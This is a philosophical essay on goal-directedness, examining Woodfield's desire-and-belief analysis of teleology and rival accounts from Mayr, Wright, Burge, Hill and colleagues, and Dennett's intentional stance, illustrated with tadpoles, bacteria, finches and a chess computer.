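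Woodfield's theory has to use "control" in a looser sense than continuous correction by feedback, because the fish in the net was partly just thrashing about. The rest of the full analysis requires the fish to believe that thrashing contributes to escaping and that now is the time to thrash. Hardly anyone would attribute those beliefs to a fish, so Woodfield must either give up one of his best examples or explain what in a fish could take the place of such beliefs.

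### What desires and beliefs are

Quilici Gonzales and colleagues accept the desire-and-belief analysis but think it doesn't go far enough, because desire and belief may be as puzzling as the goal-directed behaviour they are supposed to explain. They find little in *Teleology* that addresses this worry. Woodfield returned to the concept of desire a few years later in *Desire, Intentional Content and Teleological Explanation* (1982).

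The model would be circular if it defined a desire as a state that makes someone pursue an outcome, and pursuing an outcome as behaviour that a desire produces. Many philosophers try to avoid this by defining belief and desire by their causal roles. *Goodness and Desire* (Boyle and Lavin, 2010) quotes a definition of this kind by Michael Smith. Roughly, a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the subject perceives that it is not so, whereas a desire for it to be so tends to survive that perception and disposes the subject to bring it about. When Peter opens the cupboard and sees an empty shelf, he stops believing that his tablets are there, but he still wants some and sets off for the chemist.

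Boyle and Lavin argue that this strategy fails for the desire to *do* something. Smith's definition requires the object of a desire to be a state of affairs that can obtain or not obtain. Suppose someone wants to walk to the shop. If the desire is to have got there, a strong wind that blew them to the door would satisfy it, which seems wrong. If the desire is to be on the way, they could have it without caring whether they arrived. Combining the two doesn't help, because they want to arrive *by* walking there. Boyle and Lavin conclude that we can explain what this person wants only by using the concept of deliberate action, so we cannot use the desire to explain what deliberate action is.

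Their target is the causal theory of action in general, but the argument seems to apply to Woodfield's full analysis, which includes a desire to take an antibiotic. Woodfield could reply that his analysis would still be informative. He was not trying to describe goals without mentioning minds, and the claim that "in order to" refers to desires and beliefs is substantive, since feedback theorists deny it. This reply is less helpful to someone trying to find out whether an unfamiliar system has goals, because that person needs an independent way to tell whether it has desires.

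Boyle and Lavin's argument also does not affect the starting point of the analysis. Peter's desire for his flu to be cured has an ordinary state of affairs as its object. If his flu cleared up on its own, he would have what he wanted.

### The core concept and the analogical extension

Taken strictly, both analyses would deny goals to plants, primitive animals and inorganic systems, because none of these has mental states. Woodfield avoided this by distinguishing two concepts. According to Okasha, our *core concept* of goal-directedness involves wanting to achieve a goal, and our *broader concept* applies to any process produced by an inner state suitably analogous to wanting. Quilici Gonzales and colleagues describe the extension as covering inner states analogous to desires *and beliefs*.

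Whether a plant can have a goal depends on how much of the core concept the broader concept preserves. A plant might have a state that resembles wanting light, in that it persists until the plant reaches the light, but no state that resembles a belief about how to get there. If an analogue of wanting is enough, the plant may have a goal. If the broader concept preserves the whole structure of the core concept, the plant must also have an analogue of the belief that bending its stem contributes to reaching the light.

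Whether a system counts as goal-directed depends on how closely its inner states must resemble desires and beliefs, and the word "suitably" does not specify this. An inner state might resemble a desire or belief in its causal role, in being about something, or in how it responds to evidence.

Resemblance in causal role is the easiest to find. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, starts from the principle that a thinking system does what it thinks will bring about what it wants. He illustrates this structure with a thermostat, which "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing the switch will make it warmer, and so closes it. He thinks that the philosopher Ned Block's example of a vending machine lacks this structure. The machine supplies a Coke for a dime in one state and for a nickel in the other, but in neither state does it do anything to get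 the coin it might be said to want.

A test based on causal role excludes some machines but includes the thermostat, which Woodfield was prepared to exclude. Smith's definition of belief and desire also includes it. The bend in the metal strip disappears as the room warms up, rather as a belief disappears when the world changes. The dial setting stays the same and disposes the device to make the room match it, rather as a desire does. If these similarities are enough, Woodfield need not say that people project the builder's purpose onto the thermostat. He could say that it has a goal in the broader sense, but his theory would then count much the same things as goal-directed as a feedback theory does.

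A stricter standard would require the inner state to be *about* the outcome. Being about the outcome is what let the simple analysis handle failure and goals that do not exist. A salmon can be on its way to a vanished stream only if something in it is directed at that stream. If an analogue of desire need not be about anything, the broader concept faces the old problems again. Nagel's objection that nothing in a tadpole's genes usefully resembles a desire to become a frog is partly a doubt about whether such cases involve suitable states. The requirement also makes the extension less generous than it first seems, because deciding which systems have states that are about anything is almost as difficult as deciding which systems have desires.

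Responsiveness to evidence is a still stricter requirement. If Peter reads that antibiotics do nothing against viruses, he will probably stop believing that his tablets will help, and he will then stop wanting to take them. By contrast, a thermostat with its switch wired backwards will go on making the room hotter indefinitely. Its strip registers the temperature, but no part of the device registers whether switching on the heating has the right effect on the temperature. So Bennett's claim that the thermostat "thinks" that closing the switch will warm the room is rather generous. But requiring this kind of responsiveness may also exclude the fish, if it would go on thrashing about in the net even if that did no good.

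Aboutness seems to be the best criterion for whether a system has goals. If causal role were enough, a thermostat would count as having them. Responsiveness to evidence seems to distinguish beliefs from simpler states rather than systems with goals from systems without them. A fish that is trying to escape may be bad at learning that its efforts are useless and still have the goal of escaping. But Woodfield's wording is compatible with a looser reading, and a defender could say that the broader concept has no sharp boundary.

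But vagueness would make it harder for him to oppose projectionism. If only our own sense of similarity determines whether a plant's inner states are *sufficiently* like desires, then whether the plant has a goal depends partly on us. Okasha thinks Nagel was right about the tadpole, but adds that Woodfield's view may still have a defensible implication, that attributing goals in biology involves some anthropomorphism. Woodfield could accept this as a point about the origin of the broader concept, which people may have formed by comparing other things with themselves, even if the similarities they noticed are real.

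Neither the simple nor the full analysis explicitly requires that there be something it is like to want the goal, or that Peter be aware of wanting it. Nagel classed Woodfield as an adherent of what he called the intentional view of goals, whose supporters, in Okasha's summary, take the conscious pursuit of a goal by an intelligent agent as the paradigm case. But other cases can lack some features of the paradigm. A general requirement of consciousness would also be hard to combine with the analogical extension, which is supposed to apply to things without mental states. Consciousness could still enter the core concept indirectly, if nothing could count as a real desire without it, but the analysis does not settle whether this is so.

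### Things happen because they are good

In his last chapter, Woodfield tried to show that all teleological descriptions express the same basic idea. He had already argued that natural functions involve the good of an organism. On his account, the heart beats in order to circulate the blood because circulation contributes to survival, which is good for the animal. To fit goals into the same pattern, he proposed replacing "S wants G" with "S believes that G is good". Under this proposal, Peter took the antibiotic because he believed that curing his flu would be good and that taking an antibiotic would contribute to curing it.

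Woodfield compared four kinds of teleological description and found a causal and an evaluative element in each. Something contributes to an outcome, or someone believes that it does, and the outcome is good, or someone believes that it is. He concluded that the four kinds are variations on a single theme, that something happens because it is good. Bedau, who also thinks that goals involve value, therefore counts him as an ally.

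The proposal would explain why we use the same words for people, hearts and tea strainers. But in *Woodfield's Analysis of Teleology* (1984), the philosopher Lowell Nissen argues that this unity is an illusion. One of his objections is that "good" changes meaning from one kind of description to another.

| Kind of description | Example | What "good" means, according to Nissen |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed behaviour | Peter took an antibiotic in order to cure his flu | Desired |
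| Function of an artefact | The strainer has small holes in order to keep back the tea leaves | Desired |
| Function of a behaviour | The calf sucks in order to get milk | Beneficial |
| Function of a natural part | The heart beats in order to circulate the blood | Beneficial |

One meaning can easily apply without the other, since a plant can benefit from water without wanting anything, and a person can want something that does them no good. Bedau gives a fairly precise account of benefit, on which something is good for a thing only if it promotes that thing's own interests, which do not depend on what anyone else values. Water is good for a plant in this sense but not for the whirlpool in a draining bath, although the whirlpool needs water to continue.

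Quilici Gonzales and colleagues give a more extreme example. If "good" means desired, death is good from the point of view of someone who wants to die. But when Woodfield discusses functions, he says that death could not possibly count as a good. He can hold both views only by using "good" in two senses, and then his four kinds of description no longer share a single evaluative element.

Nissen also objects that Woodfield overlooked the difference between being good and *seeming* good. The heart beats because circulation is good for the animal, but Peter acts because a cure seems good to him, and he would act the same way if he were wrong. So it isn't true in general that things happen because they are good. Woodfield can't have missed the difference entirely, because the reviewers quote him as saying that things happen because they lead, *or because someone believes that they lead*, to something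 good. But this "or" joins two rather different explanations. He can still say that they resemble each other, which is perhaps all that "variations on a single theme" needs to mean, but that is weaker than saying that everything teleological happens because it is good.

The reviewers also question Woodfield's account of functions. He rejected the evolutionary account, on which a part's function is its contribution to survival and reproduction, because of an example from the philosopher Richard Sorabji in which a mechanism relieves the pain of a fatal heart attack. Woodfield thought the mechanism would have a function even though it would do nothing for survival. Yet to explain why parts such as the heart exist, he has to restrict the relevant goods to survival and reproduction, and the word "good" then seems to add nothing to the evolutionary account. The reviewers also point out that the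 sound of the heart benefits people today, because doctors use it in diagnosis, but nobody thinks that making a sound is one of the heart's functions.

### Wanting what one thinks bad

Even setting functions aside, it is not obvious that wanting something involves believing it is good. Someone can want a cigarette while being convinced that smoking it would be bad for them. Woodfield therefore had to stipulate special senses of "believes" and "good" for his reformulation, so that the smoker can believe smoking is good while sincerely denying that it is good.

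According to Nissen, this special sense of "believes" makes the other half of the analysis unintelligible. Peter is also supposed to believe that taking an antibiotic *contributes* to curing his flu, and this has to be an ordinary belief, which he would give up if he learned it was false. Woodfield could reply that he is using "believes" in two senses. This makes the analysis intelligible again, but "believes that G is good" then looks like little more than a new label for wanting G.

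Replacing "good" with "desired" makes the analysis worse, and Nissen calls the result incoherent. On this version, Peter took the antibiotic because he believed that curing his flu was desired. But believing that something is desired is different from desiring it. Peter might believe that his employer wants him cured while he would rather stay in bed. If he has to believe that *he* desires it, the analysis requires thoughts about his own desires, and most animals presumably lack such thoughts. It also brings back the concept it was meant to replace.

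He also denies that all goals are desired, an objection that applies to the original analysis as well. Suppose a woman visits a tiresome uncle purely out of duty. Her goal is to keep him company, but she may truthfully say that she doesn't want to. The usual reply is that philosophers use "desire" broadly, and Boyle and Lavin note a long tradition of using it for whatever state produces animate movement. In that sense she does desire to keep him company. The reply works, but it makes desires less like the familiar urges and cravings that first made the theory appealing. It also makes it harder to say that everything desired seems good, since a state can produce movement without involving any evaluation.

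The idea that people desire only what they regard as good in some way predates Woodfield and goes back to Aristotle. Philosophers call it the guise of the good. Recent critics have offered counterexamples. Boyle and Lavin quote two from the philosopher Gary Watson, in which a mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent's face with the racket. Watson argues that neither of them sees any value in what they want.

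Boyle and Lavin reply that the object of a desire is often unclear. Someone who wants to hurt a former lover may see nothing good in the lover's pain, but may see the action as getting even, and so as good in at least one respect. This description might fit the squash player, but it is harder to apply to the mother. Boyle and Lavin do not deny that people sometimes want things that they believe, on reflection, have nothing good about them. They claim that we can understand such desires only as perversions of a capacity to represent things as good. This is a claim about what sort of capacity desire is, and no single example can refute it.

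Another reply appeals to how things seem rather than to what the agent believes. *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good* argues that desire is a state in which its object seems good, and offers a new account of evaluative content to meet the standard objections. The smoker would then be like someone who sees two lines in an optical illusion as unequal while knowing that they are the same length. This is a clear improvement on Woodfield's wording, because a cigarette can seem good to someone who doesn't believe that it is. But it would make Nissen's other objection more serious, since the explanation of Peter's behaviour would be even further removed from the actual goodness of the cure.

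A causal theory of goals also has no obvious need for the guise of the good. Boyle and Lavin make this point about causal theories of action generally. If an action is a movement caused in the right way by the right inner states, requiring one of those states to represent something as good looks arbitrary. They discuss the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who has an unaccountable impulse to turn on every radio he sees. He does not want to hear anything and sees nothing good in the radios being on. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon doubts that this impulse deserves the name "desire". Even if Scanlon is right, the man presumably has the goal of turning the radio on, and he might cross the room or move a chair to do it.

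Like Woodfield, Boyle and Lavin think, in their own defence of the guise of the good, that the behaviour of people and animals, and even the growth of plants, have a common teleological structure, which involves a standard of goodness that comes from the kind of thing each is. But they defend this view by rejecting the causal theory of action, and Woodfield's analysis of Peter is a causal theory, so he could not adopt their defence without giving up much of his full analysis.

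Woodfield's own example of a calf sucking a tail is also awkward for the reformulation. He introduced it to show that an animal's goal need not benefit the animal. If an animal must believe that its goal is good, the calf must believe that sucking a tail is good, and we have no reason to attribute that belief to it. The original analysis requires only that the calf wants to suck the tail.

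## Goals in organisms without beliefs or desires

In 1977 Nagel objected that Woodfield's model cannot account for a tadpole's development into a frog. Nagel thought it obvious that this process has a goal, although a tadpole has no wish to become a frog and no beliefs about how to do it. Woodfield had extended his concept to inner states sufficiently like desires and beliefs, so for the model to apply, something in the tadpole would have to resemble one or the other. Okasha quotes Nagel's suggestion that this might be "a complex subsystem of genetic materials", which Nagel thought does not usefully resemble either. If Nagel is right, the model is too strong, because it denies goals to processes that have them.

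Woodfield could reply that something else in the tadpole is similar enough to a desire. Thyroid hormone looks more promising than the genes. As its level in the blood rises, the legs grow and the tail shrinks, and a tadpole without a thyroid gland never becomes a frog. The hormone starts and sustains the change, much as Peter's wish to be cured started and sustained his desire for a tablet. But the legs and the tail respond to the same hormone in opposite ways, so the hormone does not specify what shape to produce. Woodfield could count it as an analogue of desire only if a similar causal role were enough, and by that standard a thermostat would have goals too.

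Woodfield could instead deny that development has a goal. Because he had a separate account of functions, he could still accept that a tadpole's tail shrinks in order to prepare the animal for life on land, without accepting that this is anything's goal. Okasha gives him some support, because he doesn't think we can restate the goal of an internal process as a goal of the whole organism. A tadpole that darts away from a newt is doing something, whereas losing its tail is something that happens to it.

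Woodfield would then have to explain why so many theorists got a central case wrong. Perhaps they grouped together processes that are only superficially alike. Okasha points out that a tadpole's metamorphosis, a salamander's regrowth of a lost limb and a salmon's return to its stream all reach an endpoint reliably, but that understanding how one works doesn't help us understand the others. Another difficulty is that the analogical extension was supposed to include plants. A plant turns towards the light by growing, so if growth never has a goal, it is difficult to see how a plant could have one.

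The tadpole therefore does not refute the model, but Woodfield must either accept a very loose analogy with desires and beliefs or limit goals to a rather narrow class. The choice is harder with simple organisms that clearly do things. Several biologists and philosophers attribute goals to these organisms for reasons unrelated to any resemblance to minds.

### Programs and histories

Mayr thought that a process is goal-directed if an evolved program guides it to an endpoint, where it stops. He mainly used "program" to mean instructions in an organism's DNA that natural selection has built up over many generations. For example, the goal of a bacterium's movement may be to reach a region with more oxygen. The program exists before the process begins, so the future does not have to cause the past. Mayr called a program "closed" if its instructions are fixed and "open" if experience can modify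 it, and he thought that most complex animal behaviour comes from open programs.

Nagel's counterexample was the knee reflex. It is as much a product of evolved instructions as anything else in the body, but a leg that jerks when a doctor taps it does not seem to be pursuing a goal. Nagel also thought Mayr could not consistently exclude merely automatic processes, because that would exclude the workings of a clock, which Mayr wanted to include.

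Okasha's objection from modern genetics is more serious. Conditions outside the genome often affect which genes are active, so the genome reacts to its surroundings as well as influencing what happens next. For example, spadefoot toad tadpoles turn into toads sooner if their pond is drying up. A defender of Mayr could reply that a program can contain conditional instructions. But Mayr also held that the program *initiates* the process, and the shrinking pond seems to initiate it just as much. Okasha concludes that Mayr favours genetic causes over environmental ones without a good reason. The theory also fits people badly, because someone can have the goal of writing an article without any evolved program that encodes the article.

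Larry Wright proposed a formula that does not mention programs. In *Teleological Explanations* (1976), he held that S does B for the sake of G if and only if:

- B tends to bring about G;
- B occurs *because* it tends to bring about G.

The marble fails the second condition. Rolling down the side of the bowl tends to bring it to the bottom, but it rolls because of gravity and the slope, not because rolling has this tendency. A bacterium that swims towards oxygen may pass, because its ancestors survived by swimming in this way. A rat that presses a lever because pressing has brought it food before may also pass. Natural selection explains the bacterium's behaviour and learning explains the rat's, but in both cases the behaviour occurs partly because of what it tends to achieve.

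Peter's case is a problem for Wright's formula, because he takes antibiotics to cure his flu, and antibiotics do not tend to cure flu. Wright could say that taking *medicine* tends to cure illness, but then whether Peter has the goal depends on how broadly we describe what he did. The formula also seems to count too much behavior as goal-directed. Suppose someone has a rash that itches more the more they scratch it. Scratching tends to keep the rash irritated, and the scratching continues because it has that effect, but nobody scratches in order to keep a rash irritated.

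Requiring that natural selection or learning explain the behaviour would help. But then the goal of the plankton's changes of depth would probably be safety from predators, not steady light as Wright claimed. His "because" could refer to what controls the movement now or to why it evolved, and the two readings imply different goals.

### Organisms that keep themselves going

Another group of philosophers looks for goals in how an organism works now, whatever its history. Unlike a rock, an organism has to keep taking in energy and rebuilding its parts or it will die. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, explain how this could create standards of success. The liver, lungs and veins can maintain themselves only if the heart pumps blood at a suitable rate, and the heart depends on them in turn. The suitable rate of such a process depends on the state of the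 rest of the body, so someone who has held their breath for two minutes needs to breathe faster than usual. On this view, the organism's most general goal is to keep itself going.

Barandiaran and Rama acknowledge that vortices and convection cells also sustain themselves in a simple way, but reply that living things also produce their own parts. This is a real difference, but it is not obvious why producing one's own parts should turn persistence into a goal.

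The more serious difficulty is that many goals have little to do with the organism's survival. Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn, and Woodfield's calf gets nothing from the cow's tail. Okasha describes an ant infected with a liver fluke, a parasite that needs to get into a sheep. Every evening the fluke makes the ant climb a blade of grass and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The climb looks goal-directed, but it helps the fluke, not the ant, to survive. The need for self-maintenance may explain why organisms have goals at all, but it does not explain which goal a particular behaviour has.

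Barandiaran and Rama try to fill this gap by describing a second kind of self-maintenance. Each time an animal acts on a habit, it strengthens the nerves and muscles involved, which makes the habit easier to repeat. A single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, but an animal's habits depend on one another, and maintaining the whole network is different from staying alive. This could explain why a person might go to great trouble to drink ginger ale from a particular glass, or keep smoking even though it damages their lungs.

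They describe a goal as a constraint on these habits. Imagine a ball rolling on an elastic blanket that changes shape as the ball moves, where a goal is like a hollow that draws the ball in. This sounds like the marble again, and Barandiaran and Rama recognise the danger. If every such hollow were a goal, nothing could ever fail, because wherever the ball stopped would be its goal. The main goal of every animal would be to die. They therefore compare the agent to the process that reshapes the blanket and not to the ball, and they set three requirements:

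- **Initiation.** The goal must shape the behaviour from the start. If someone out walking finds a 50-euro note, finding it was not the goal of the walk, though picking it up is the goal of bending down.
- **Execution.** The agent must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another method when something blocks its way.
- **Termination.** Success must lead the agent on to something else. After a failure, it must try again in a way that is sensitive to the goal, or give up. A faulty washing machine that repeats the same cycle does neither.

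Barandiaran and Rama's main example is an error that babies make at about eight to twelve months. An experimenter hides a toy at place A at least three times, and the baby finds it there each time. The experimenter then hides it at place B while the baby watches. After a few seconds' delay, the baby reaches for A. More hidings at A make the error more likely. Babies do much better if they stand up for the search at B, and they do not reliably make the error when they only have to look. Barandiaran and Rama conclude that the baby still has the goal of finding the toy, but that its habit of reaching for A conflicts with that goal.

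This is awkward for Woodfield, whose model implies that the baby wants the toy and believes that reaching for A will help to get it. It would be odd if standing up changed that belief. He could say that the belief is weak and that posture affects memory, but it seems simpler to say that the baby wants the toy and reaches for A out of habit. The example casts doubt on the requirement of a belief, but not on the requirement that something in the baby be directed at the toy. Barandiaran and Rama say that the whole course of an action must be implicit at every moment of it, and accept that some theorists would call this a representation of the future.

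Their account probably doesn't apply to bacteria. It depends on habits that nervous systems make possible, and giving up a goal is supposed to leave some trace of frustration, regret or relief.

### Bacteria as agents

The gut bacterium *E. coli* finds food by chemotaxis. It swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles for a fraction of a second, then sets off in a new, more or less random direction. It compares the concentration of certain chemicals now with the concentration a few seconds ago, and tumbles less often when the change is favourable, but it does not steer towards food. Suppose it swims at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last one and a half seconds towards the food and one second away from it. After one run in each direction, it is ten micrometres closer.

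Receptors on the bacterium's surface let it compare the current concentration of a chemical with the concentration a moment ago. When they bind more of the chemical than before, they reduce a signal that makes the bacterium tumble. The cell then slowly adjusts the receptors' sensitivity, and tumbling returns to its normal rate even if the concentration remains high. These adjustments serve as a short memory because they reflect the earlier concentration.

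A thermostat fits Woodfield's model better than this bacterium does, because its dial resembles a desire and its strip resembles a belief. The bacterium's receptors register whether conditions are improving, but it has no obvious equivalent of a dial. Nothing in it corresponds to reaching the food or having had enough, and the only level it restores is its own rate of tumbling. If having a goal depends on resembling a creature that wants and believes, the thermostat is more likely to have one than the bacterium. Anyone who finds this absurd must think that the bacterium's goal comes from something other than such a resemblance.

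Fulda (2017) argues in *Natural Agency* that the assumption that agency requires cognition, which he calls Cartesian, forces us to treat bacteria as either mere automata or full-blown cognizers. He thinks they are too adaptive to be automata but lack a thinking creature's open-ended ability to respond to rational norms. He proposes that agency is the capacity of a whole organism to respond to *affordances*, the opportunities and dangers that its surroundings present. Sugar is an opportunity to feed for a bacterium but not for a stone. This capacity comes in degrees, so bacteria can be simple agents and people much more sophisticated ones.

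Fulda's middle position is attractive because it does not attribute a mind to the bacterium. But Woodfield also sought a middle position by introducing states that are *like* desires and beliefs, so rejecting the choice between automata and thinkers does not refute him. Affordances also seem to depend on goals. Sugar is an opportunity for the bacterium because it needs sugar, but we still have to explain what makes getting sugar a goal. Fulda could appeal to the way the organism maintains itself, but then he would face the difficulties of that view.

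Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, also argues that agency is older than thought. He holds that an organism acts when it behaves as a whole, in a coordinated way that serves its functions. A paramecium, a single-celled creature that swims by beating its tiny hairs, can therefore act without perceiving anything. On Burge's view, perception requires representing a thing as the same when conditions such as light or distance change, which a paramecium cannot do. Its behaviour can still go well or badly, because there are natural standards for how well it fulfils its functions, whether or not anyone is aware of them.

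Burge's requirement that the whole organism act excludes digestion and the kidneys' regulation of water, and probably the tadpole's metamorphosis too. This is a much better test of agency than having a goal. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), which starts from the theory that larger fields direct goal-directed things, similarly treats only some goal-directed systems as agents. However, Burge's test relies on judgements about which movements belong to the whole organism, and it is hard to see what observation would settle a dispute about them. The test also explains success in terms of functions, so it does not show that the paramecium has a goal as well as functions.

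### Mistakes and markers

One way to tell whether an organism has a goal may be to look at how it goes wrong. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mistakes in action* that goal-directed activities are alike in that they can be correct or mistaken. For example, blood should clot soon after an injury, in the right place and in the right amount. A clot that blocks a healthy artery is a mistake, and so is a failure to clot when someone is bleeding to death.

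They explain such mistakes by pointing out that organisms respond to *markers*. A marker is a feature of an object, or something reliably associated with it, that the organism can use to achieve its goal. Blood platelets, for example, cannot detect an injury as such. An injury exposes a large protein called collagen, and the platelets respond to a short sequence of amino acids that repeats along it. If a fatty deposit in an artery exposes the same sequence, the platelets start a clot even though there is no wound.

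Markers also determine when an animal stops. Food takes hours to reach the tissues that need it, so an animal that ate until they were well nourished would eat far too much. Animals stop eating partly because their stomachs have stretched. The physical form of a marker doesn't matter much as long as it is reliable, and some animals can learn new ones. The tiny worm *C. elegans* approaches the smell of the bacteria it eats, but some harmful bacteria smell similar. After exposure to the harmful bacteria, some worms avoid the smell. Hill and colleagues use this as evidence against the theory that a surrounding field directs behaviour, because the worm's response changes even though the bacteria don't.

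They think it is a mistake to define goals by states like beliefs and desires. If we discovered that no such states caused nest building, we would presumably still call it goal-directed. They prefer to describe goal-directedness first and investigate its causes afterwards, and they suggest that the clearest examples might be systems like blood clotting, which nobody thinks have beliefs.

This is good advice for biologists, but it does not show that Woodfield was wrong about what a goal is. Hill and colleagues deliberately separate being goal-directed from having a goal. They assume that there are survival goals, such as getting enough food, and then explain how organisms pursue them. Woodfield could make the same complaint about this that he made about feedback.

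In autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body's own cells because their markers are indistinguishable from those of an infection. The philosophers Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy objected that Nagel's theory would make destroying the body the goal of this behaviour. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy the infection, and that the marker has misdirected the attack. Their reply seems right, but neither the behaviour nor the marker makes it right, since both would be the same if the goal were to destroy the body. The goal must instead depend on what attacking such markers usually achieves, or on why the immune system evolved. But those facts could equally well give the immune system a function without giving it a goal.

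Their birdsong example is stronger. A young male zebra finch learns his song by imitating his father and practises it thousands of times. Cells in his brain that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, are more active when an attempt is closer to the father's song. This happens without any outside reward, so the bird seems to compare each attempt with a stored standard. The state that stores this standard looks like a representation of what the bird is trying to produce, not just a marker for something in the environment.

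### A goal that nobody has in mind

Okasha thinks an inner state of this kind is the best hope for anyone who believes goal-directed processes have something real in common. The state would represent the goal and help to cause the process, but it need not be conscious. A system might compare the represented goal with how things are and change its behavior, as the finch appears to do. Okasha prefers this to Mayr's program because cognitive scientists already use the concept of representation successfully, and because a person's conscious thought of a goal is one kind of representation.

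This is close to Woodfield's broader concept, provided that an analogue of desire must be about the outcome. It improves on that concept by not requiring anything like a belief about means. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which hunt by making long detours around obstacles, even when they lose sight of their prey. The spiders follow a simple rule about which way to turn, based on whether they can see horizontal lines, though they seem to plan the route. A spider could therefore have the goal of catching its prey without believing anything about the route.

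On this view, whether the tadpole can have a goal depends on whether genes can represent a frog. Okasha notes that philosophers have defended the idea that genes represent outcomes, but that it is more controversial than representation in the brain. Hill and colleagues quote a condition from the philosopher Ruth Millikan that helps to show why. A representation must be useful partly because it corresponds to what it represents. The bacterium's receptors meet this condition, since they would not help it find food if they did not reflect the concentration of chemicals around it. But they represent the present or recent past, not a goal.

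Genes are harder to judge. They are useful to a tadpole because they help to produce a frog, and there is no frog yet for them to correspond to. One could say that they represent the frog as a recipe represents a cake. Like a recipe, a gene can in a sense be wrong or badly followed. However, we can already explain this by saying that the gene has failed to perform its function. Calling the gene a representation as well seems useful only if the organism does something more with it, such as checking its own progress against it.

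A salamander regrows a missing limb and stops when the limb is complete, which suggests that something in its cells specifies the finished shape. If its hand is cut off and the stump is treated with retinoic acid, a relative of vitamin A, the animal can grow a whole arm from the wrist. The treatment must therefore change some state in the cells that helps determine what they build. But this state may represent only the cells' position in the body, with local interactions producing the rest of the limb. To show that it represents the limb, a biologist would need evidence that the cells compare what they have built with what the state specifies.

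Until there is such evidence, it is reasonable to attribute goals in this sense to the finch but not to the bacterium or the developing tadpole. Woodfield can accept that result, but it greatly narrows his broader concept. Okasha concludes more generally that if no inner representation is common to these processes, or if it picks out the wrong ones, the things theorists have called goal-directed do not form a natural kind.

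## Goals as attributions made by an observer

If the finch, the tadpole and the bacterium share no kind of inner state, it may be a mistake to look for goals inside them. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) began instead with the person trying to work out what a system will do next. He called something an intentional system if people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it.

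### Dennett's chess computer

Suppose someone is playing chess against a computer and wants to predict its next move. Dennett described three ways of doing this:

- From the *physical stance*, the player traces the currents through the machine and applies the laws of physics. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation.
- From the *design stance*, the player follows the program's instructions and assumes that nothing breaks down. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of his time were already too complex for this, even for their designers.
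- From the *intentional stance*, the player assumes that the computer aims to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose the most rational move. If the player leaves a queen undefended, the computer will probably take it.

The player can make the prediction about the queen without knowing the program, and would make the same prediction about any competent opponent. The prediction can fail if the computer has a design flaw or the player misjudges which move is best. The player can then revise the attribution, for example by supposing that the computer looks only two moves ahead. Dennett points out that we treat people much the same way. When someone does something unexpected, we first suppose that they hadn't heard the news or wanted something else, and only later doubt their rationality.

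Dennett thought it misplaced to keep wondering whether a computer *really* has beliefs and desires, because we do the same calculation and make the same predictions whether we attribute "beliefs" or an "information store" to it. In 1971 he did not claim that intentional systems really have beliefs, but his later view was bolder. As jbkjr explains in *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), Dennett held that belief is an objective phenomenon, though we can detect it only by adopting the intentional stance.

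Martians who could predict every human movement from physics would have no need to attribute goals to anyone. But if one commuter cycles to the station, another takes a taxi, and a third runs because her car won't start, the Martians could calculate all three journeys without noticing that each person is doing whatever will get them there before the train leaves. This pattern exists whether or not the Martians notice it. Someone who knows no physiology can use it to predict that a fourth commuter, who has a flat tyre, will look for a lift. If we rely only on such patterns when we say that people have goals, it is hard to see what further fact could separate real goals from apparent ones.

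Okasha points out that a further fact that made no difference to behaviour also could not be tested for. He thinks Dennett may well be right that there is no sharp line between real and "as if" beliefs and desires. But he adds that some attributions are clearly anthropomorphic, and that experiments cannot settle whether the distinction exists.

Other writers draw weaker claims from Dennett. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats the usefulness of ascribing agency to a system as good evidence that it is an intentional agent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about the system's nature. Woodfield could accept either position. But he must reject the claim that having a goal consists in being predictable from the intentional stance, because on his model a man runs in order to catch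 a train only if a desire and a belief produce his running.

A machine that plays noughts and crosses illustrates the disagreement. The game has only a few thousand positions, so an engineer could store the best reply to each one and have the machine look it up. Its opponents would do well to treat it as trying to win, although nothing inside it is about winning. If an analogue of desire must be about the outcome, Woodfield has to deny that the machine has this goal. Dennett could say that we don't need the intentional stance here, because the list is short enough to read. But then whether the machine has a goal would depend, oddly, on how easy its list is for us to read.

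### Projecting goals onto things

Projectivists, whom Woodfield called projectionists, think that we attribute goals to things that lack them, and there is psychological evidence that we are prone to do this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites research in which simple patterns of motion gave people the impression of something alive and pursuing a goal. Okasha cites studies suggesting that, from a young age, people tend to see purpose where there is none. This tendency makes our impressions of goals unreliable, but it doesn't show that they are always wrong.

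Dennett is not a projectivist in this sense. Suppose an animated film shows a triangle following a circle around a screen, and a viewer says that the triangle wants to catch the circle. A projectivist would call this a mistake or a convenient fiction, however well it fits. Dennett would say that whether the viewer is right depends on whether the attribution keeps predicting what the triangle does. If the animator drew the film without any plan, the predictions will soon fail.

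Okasha suggests that a firefly's mating display, a tadpole's metamorphosis and the immune system's production of T cells may have nothing in common except the reaction they provoke in us. The firefly behaves as it would if it were consciously trying to attract a mate, and the tadpole develops as it would if somebody had designed it to become a frog, so we put them in the same category. Even if only our reaction unites the category, an individual member such as the firefly might still have an inner state that represents its goal.

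Woodfield accepted that we project goals onto the thermostat, so projectivists disagree with him about how far projection extends. Okasha's suggestion conflicts with Woodfield's broader concept, which groups processes together because their causes really resemble desires and beliefs. If Okasha is right, we group the processes by how we react to them, and any resemblance between their causes is a coincidence.

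The ethologist David McFarland went much further. According to Okasha, he thought that even human behaviour is not really goal-directed and that natural selection has given us the delusion that it is. This view is hard to combine with projectivism, because someone who projects a goal onto a tadpole must be able to think about goals, and it would be strange if people could think about outcomes but never desire them.

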